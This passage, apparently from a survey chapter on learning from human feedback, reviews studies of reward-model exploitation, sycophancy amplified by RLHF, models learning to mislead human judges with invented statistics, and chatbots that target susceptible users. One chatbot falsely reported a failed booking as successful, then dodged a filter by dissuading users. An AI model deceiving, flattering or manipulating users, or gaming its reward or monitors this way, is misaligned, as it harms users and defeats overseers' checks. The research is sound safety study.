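Modelling the change directly requires knowing what kind of change it is. Keswani and colleagues suggest reweighting the data when raters really change their minds, and using noise-tolerant training when the changes are random. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove their guarantees for idealised learners, and Yao and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data. COACH has trained a physical robot, though with a single expert trainer.

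Telling raters how the system will use their answers should help those who want to teach it. In Cen and colleagues' music experiment, this information changed how people used the player, but the researchers didn't measure whether it improved recommendations. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) tested the related idea of showing teachers what the learner currently believes. They asked 87 people online to teach a virtual character to sort objects into three bins. Objects near the bins belonged in the closest one, while objects further out belonged in the bin of the same shape. In one version, each time the teacher picked an object, the character first moved towards the bin it predicted she would use.

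The signal helped when the character started with a strong bias towards the closest bin. Teachers noticed the bias and gave more examples of the shape rule, and the character sorted more accurately. The signal made no difference to accuracy when the character started without a bias. When the character couldn't perceive shape at all, its accuracy fell because teachers kept trying to teach a rule it could not learn, though they ended up with a more realistic view of its abilities. Everyone taught without the signal first, so practice may explain some of the improvement, but practice alone would probably have raised accuracy in the other conditions too.

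Huang and colleagues then repeated the biased version with a real robot, which looked at the bin it expected the teacher to choose. Nine of the 17 participants realised what the robot's gaze meant, while some of the others thought it was nodding. Only the nine who understood the gaze taught the robot better with it than without it.

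## Systems that learn to exploit their raters

Training on comparisons rewards a system for scoring well, which it can sometimes do without doing better work. Suppose students rate a tutoring assistant. The reward model may overrate numbered lists, so the assistant turns every explanation into a list that students find useless. The students may mistake confident wrong proofs for correct ones, so the assistant learns to write confident wrong proofs. Or they may get used to ready-made answers and stop wanting to understand the subject, which makes them easier to please.

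Each problem needs a different remedy. More comparisons would lower the score for useless lists, because students dislike them, but not for wrong proofs, which students choose, so someone has to check the proofs. If what the students want has changed, their answers are still accurate, and someone has to decide whether the change was good for them.

### How training finds overrated outputs

A rare error in a reward model can become the system's usual behaviour. Suppose 99% of an assistant's replies are worth 1 point and score 1, while the other 1% are worth −5 but score 2 by mistake. Random checks would find the scores right 99% of the time. But training multiplies each reply's probability by e^(r/β), where r is its score, so the trained policy gives the bad reply 2.7% of the time at β = 1, 60% at β = 0.2 and 99.6% at β = 0.1.

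Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured this effect in simulated robots. At each step, their planner takes a plan from a policy that imitates recorded behaviour and generates 256 variations on it. It scores them with a reward model fitted to comparisons, weights each by e^(score/λ), and carries out the first action of the weighted average. Lowering λ makes the planner favour high-scoring plans more strongly, much as lowering β does in training.

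In one task, a robot arm had to open a drawer, and the imitation policy succeeded in all 10 runs. One of the researchers then compared 300 pairs of clips to train a reward model. With a gentle search on the model's scores, the arm opened the drawer in all 20 runs. With a hard search, it failed in all 20, usually pulling about 10 cm short of the handle, and its total true reward was 76% lower than the imitation policy's. Hard search beat the imitation policy when it used the true reward, so the learned reward caused the failure.

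This reward model had predicted held-out comparisons with 97% accuracy, the best in the study. The problem lay in 55 pairs that the researcher had marked "can't tell". When Bakshi and Bose ranked all 300 pairs by true return instead, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they used only the 245 pairs the researcher could decide, in their true order, the drawer never opened. The planner chooses among similar plans, so its choice depends on the order of close pairs, which a test on clear-cut pairs doesn't measure.

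Bakshi and Bose also prove a bound on the damage:

true gain ≥ apparent gain − σ_e × s.

Here σ_e is the standard deviation of the reward model's errors across the candidate plans, and s measures how unevenly the planner weights them. If the planner puts equal weight on the k highest-scoring of N plans, s = √(N/k − 1). Suppose the scores of 256 plans follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and σ_e is 0.5. The 64 highest-scoring plans appear to gain 1.27 points over the average plan, and errors can reduce this by at most 0.87, so the real gain is at least 0.40. The single highest-scoring plan appears to gain about 2.8 points, but errors could reduce this by 8.

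A reward model's errors matter when they affect the plans the planner is choosing between. A model trained on 500 comparisons from a drawer task was right on 88% of held-out pairs, but its scores for the candidate plans had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns. Harder search doesn't always hurt. In a task where the arm opened a window, it helped with every number of comparisons.

### Limiting the search and collecting better comparisons

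The most direct remedy is to collect comparisons of the planner's own behaviour. When half of the 500 drawer comparisons came from this behaviour, the true return under hard search rose from 504 to 834. This agrees with Christiano and colleagues' finding that raters need to keep making comparisons throughout training.

A developer can also train several reward models and lower the score of any plan on which they disagree. With both measures, the return reached 975, compared with 898 for the imitation policy. Penalising disagreement alone was less reliable. The resulting policy opened the drawer in 10 of 10 runs with simulated labels but only 1 of 10 with human labels. Models trained on the same answers share mistakes, and their disagreement understated the spread of errors by a factor of up to 2.8.

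The safest remedy in the study limits how hard the planner searches. Someone ranks 100 pairs of the planner's own candidate plans, and the planner searches less if the reward model often disagrees with the rankings. In the drawer task and another in which the arm slides a plate, this kept 86% to 94% of the imitation policy's return. Those rankings were based on the true return, which nobody has for a real robot. The drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs when the person who had labelled the training comparisons did the ranking, but in all 10 when another person did it. A rater can't reveal a mistake that the reward model has learned from her. All the tasks were simulated, and only two people supplied the human labels for the arm.

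Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, train language models to find a reward model's likely errors so that people can label them. They use preference models, which take two replies and predict which one a person would choose. The search is a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds after seeing the move. The Leader, a language model, writes a reply to a prompt. The Follower, another language model, reads it and writes an alternative. Five preference models then judge the pair, and training solves

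min over Leaders, max over Followers, of the average variance of the five predictions,

with a KL penalty on each player. The Follower learns to write alternatives that split the five models, and the Leader learns to write replies that are hard to attack in this way.

Disagreement among the five models was a moderately good sign of error. Their average prediction was right on 92.0% of held-out comparisons in the tenth where they disagreed least, and on 59.4% in the tenth where they disagreed most. Formenti and colleagues then set a disagreement threshold that 10% of the untrained players' comparisons exceeded. After training, 33.7% exceeded it, and the share of all comparisons that both exceeded it and were predicted wrongly rose from 4.4% to 9.6%.

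These gains are per comparison generated. Human labels cost much more than generating comparisons, and the results per label are less encouraging. Among comparisons above the threshold, the average prediction was wrong for 29.7% of those from the trained players and, by the figures above, roughly 44% of those from the untrained ones. A person who labelled only these comparisons would therefore find fewer errors per label after training, though perhaps more of the kind that a policy would exploit. The overall share of wrong predictions also fell, from 34.3% to 19.4%.

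The five preference models stayed fixed, and Formenti and colleagues leave open whether correcting the errors would make the models harder to exploit. A language model also stood in for the human judges, so an "error" means a disagreement with the language model.

### When a bias towards agreement grows

A reward model can predict raters' judgments perfectly and still train a system badly if the raters make mistakes. The system may learn to give optimistic advice, which wins high ratings by raising expectations, or to endorse a user's view even when it is wrong (sycophancy).

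Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training increases it. Suppose a user thinks that muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising. Before training, a share p of the assistant's replies agree with her and the rest correct her. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) over the agreeing replies, and m₀ its average over the corrections. Applying the same reweighting to both groups gives

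share that agree after training = p m₁ / (p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀).

The odds of agreement change by a factor of m₁/m₀, so agreement becomes more likely exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. An assistant that almost never agrees with the mistake initially will still rarely agree with it afterward, unless m₁/m₀ is very large.

When β is large, e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the condition becomes simpler: agreement grows if agreeing replies have the higher average score. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two average scores is

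B = average of ln(P(agreeing reply wins) / P(correction wins)),

taken over all pairs of one agreeing reply and one correction. A positive B therefore means that a bias in the comparisons will grow, at least under gentle training.

Raters can choose agreeing replies most of the time even when B is not positive. Suppose four in five agreeing replies are plausible and beat any correction 75% of the time. The remaining fifth also recommend a dangerous diet and win only once in 200 comparisons. Agreeing replies then win 60% of the time overall. But a 75% win rate adds only 1.10 to a reply's score, while winning once in 200 subtracts 5.29. The average is 0.8 × 1.10 − 0.2 × 5.29 = −0.18, so very gentle training makes agreement slightly less common.

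Strict training reverses this result because the highest-scoring replies come to dominate. If the assistant above starts out agreeing half the time, training at β = 0.1 makes it agree more than 99.99% of the time, almost always without the diet.

The highest-scoring replies can also be corrections. Suppose every agreeing reply scores 1, nine in ten corrections score 0, and the tenth is so clear and kind that it scores 3. Agreeing replies win 67% of comparisons and have the higher average score, so gentle training increases agreement. Stronger training, at β = 0.1, produces a policy that almost always gives the correction that scores 3. A developer therefore needs to know how the best replies of each kind score, as well as how often each kind wins.

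Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models on questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For 30% to 40% of the prompts, replies that agreed with the user had the higher average score. The researchers then had a language model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the chosen reply more likely to be sycophantic on the prompts where agreement scored higher, and less likely on the others. The differences in average score may partly reflect style, because the researchers had produced the replies for that comparison by telling a model either to support the user or to be accurate.

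### How much raters favour agreement

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measures the bias toward agreement in three public sets of human comparisons. A language model graded how far each reply agreed with the user's claim, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit approval. The bias is measured by the gap, which is the share of comparisons in which raters chose the more agreeable reply minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one.

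| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen reply more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Chosen reply less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Gap on valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Much of the overall gap comes from cases where the user was right, so a good reply should agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the claim that raters generally reward flattery. In Chatbot Arena, however, voters favoured replies that endorsed mistaken moral claims, so the 23.4% gap there is harder to justify.

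Those voters were judging replies to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes sycophancy worse, because people with a mistaken belief are likely to prefer a reply that shares it. The Chatbot Arena result fits the conjecture, but the three datasets also differ in their questions, instructions and raters.

A small score gap can still have a large effect after training. In HH-RLHF, when two replies differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won 59% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.35. If that gap applied equally to every false claim, an assistant that agreed with false claims 20% of the time before training would agree about 90% of the time after training at β = 0.1. With the Community Alignment figures, it would agree about 40% of the time. These are illustrations, not forecasts, because the real gap varies so much between kinds of claim.

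In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become sycophantic. According to Shapira and colleagues, the company attributed this to giving too much weight to short-term preference signals in training. That explanation fits their analysis, but we can't use a company's account of one incident to separate the effect of biased ratings from the effects of the update's other changes.

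The problem also appears in more recent models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a fixed set of messages written to invite agreement. Putting the matching user's profile directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points. A conversation revealing a different person's character also raised it, while a long text without personal details lowered it slightly. The experiment shows that personal information affects these models' answers, but not that training on human comparisons taught them to respond this way.

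### Correcting the bias

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any reply that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents agreement from growing is

β ln(m₁/m₀),

or zero if m₁ is no greater than m₀. If every agreeing reply scored 0.35 more than every correction, the penalty would be 0.35. They prove that the resulting policy stays as close as possible to the one ordinary RLHF would produce. They didn't test it in training, although they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a system picked the best of several replies.

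The penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement and to tell when the user is wrong. Agreement can be subtle, as when a reply leaves out evidence against the user's view, and a policy may learn forms of agreement that the detector misses. The penalty also leaves in place any sycophancy the system had before training.

Replacing human raters with AI judges that follow written rules removes one source of bias, but the rules can introduce another. In an experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a small language model trained under rules that stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy gave inappropriate agreement more often than one trained under rules that played those values down. The difference was only 2.95 percentage points, even though the researchers had selected the values as likely to have this effect. Randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some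 cases and reduced it in others.

### More convincing but no more correct

A system can also learn to hide its own mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. The researchers gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer and 10 students ten minutes to judge each program, then compared their verdicts with the correct ones.

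For the reading task, the researchers trained one version with a general reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes and another with a reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because students in a trial run had relied on such tests.

| Training | Rise in approval, percentage points | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
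|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward model, people's verdicts were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than random guessing.

The trained reading models cited invented statistics, picked out misleading passages and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so students relied more on their own tests. Its wrong programs could pass all of the students' tests, even when they failed more of the full test set than the earlier model's programs did.

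Paying for accuracy didn't prevent this. Judges of the reading task earned $3 for each correct verdict and $1.50 for each wrong one. They used the full three minutes both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Paying raters to report honestly doesn't help when they sincerely believe a wrong answer.

When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on whether their answers were actually correct, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This works only where someone can establish the right answer. The researchers also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. They used a method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own model. The experiments used models with about 7 billion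 parameters and people working under time limits, so they don't show how well experts with more time would judge current systems.

### Systems that target susceptible users

A system that learns from its users can exploit one person's weaknesses without doing the same to others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about harmful urges, such as a temptation to use drugs. Some users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging these urges, while others rewarded it for sound advice.

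Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and give the rest sound advice. If the other 98% punish encouragement, a chatbot that treats everyone alike scores best by giving sound advice, but one that can tell the groups apart scores higher by encouraging only the 2%. In the main experiment, the users' descriptions hinted at who was gullible, but the result also held without those hints.

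Such behaviour is hard to notice. If 2% of users are susceptible, someone who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. With that share of susceptible users, the trained model scored no differently from the original on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, one of which was adding ordinary safety examples to the training data. This reduced the harm very little, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the model's scores on the public tests, so a developer could wrongly conclude that the problem was fixed.

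The other remedy used a second language model to remove conversations in which the chatbot had behaved badly. This often helped. But in a setting where the chatbot had to book tickets and the booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded when there was no filter. When the filter was added, it learned instead to talk users out of the trip, which the filter was less likely to catch.

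Paid raters offer some protection, because the system usually has no information about the person who will rate a reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. A chatbot with a memory of each user could also learn tricks that work on that particular user.

All the users in these experiments were simulated, and some were designed to reward harmful replies. The study shows that a small group of such users is enough to teach a model this behaviour, but it doesn't measure how common they are.

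### When the system changes what people want

In most of these experiments, the chatbot exploited weaknesses that users already had, but one setting comes closer to changing what a user wants. The user is unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking, and asks for advice. If she tries it, the simulation makes her enjoy it, and she rates the rest of the conversation more highly. The trained chatbot left out the drawbacks and made users much more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic, but it shows how a system can gain by first changing what a person wants and then satisfying her new preferences.

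It is hard to say whether such a change is bad, because that depends on which of her preferences count. Suppose Lena values a month of evenings with friends at 5 points and a month of evenings with a companion chatbot at 2. The chatbot persuades her to spend a month with it, after which she values a month with the chatbot at 6 and a month with friends at 1. We can compare a life in which she keeps seeing her friends and her tastes stay the same with one in which she spends every evening with the chatbot.

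| Preferences used to judge | Two months with friends | Two months with chatbot | Twelve months with friends | Twelve months with chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her initial preferences | 10 | 4 | 60 | 24 |
| Her current preferences in each month | 10 | 8 | 60 | 68 |
| Her final preferences in that version | 10 | 12 | 60 | 72 |

Her initial preferences favour her friends however long the period lasts. Using those preferences as the standard protects her from manipulation, but it would also count against changes she might later be glad of. For example, a piano teacher judged by a student's initial preferences would always have to choose music that the student liked as a beginner.

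Her final preferences favour the chatbot over both periods. A system can do well under this standard by turning people into whoever is easiest to satisfy, because each life is judged by the tastes it produced.

Over a two-month period, Lena's current preferences favour her friends, but over twelve months they favour the chatbot, because the early loss stays the same while the later gains keep adding up. A system that collects ratings over time and tries to maximise their total in effect uses this standard, so it has a reason to influence people whenever the benefit lasts long enough. The totals also assume that a point means the same to Lena before and after the change. Comparisons can't establish this, for the same reason that they couldn't show whether Maya or Tom cared more about the office.

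One cautious rule would allow only changes that a person accepts both beforehand and afterwards. It would rule out Lena's chatbot, if someone asked her before it began persuading her. But it would also block a change that she can't yet appreciate but would come to value. Williams and colleagues, citing an earlier 2024 paper by Carroll and others, doubt that any existing proposal avoids harmful influence without unrealistic assumptions.

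Developers can reduce the incentive by rewarding each reply separately, so that a system gains nothing from how a user will feel next month. The system still has an incentive to please her immediately, and the therapy chatbot learned its harmful behaviour from ratings of single replies. Rewarding longer conversations should in theory give a system more to gain from influencing users. Williams and colleagues found no significant increase in harm when they used conversations of up to 10 steps instead of one or two, but they attributed this to unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.
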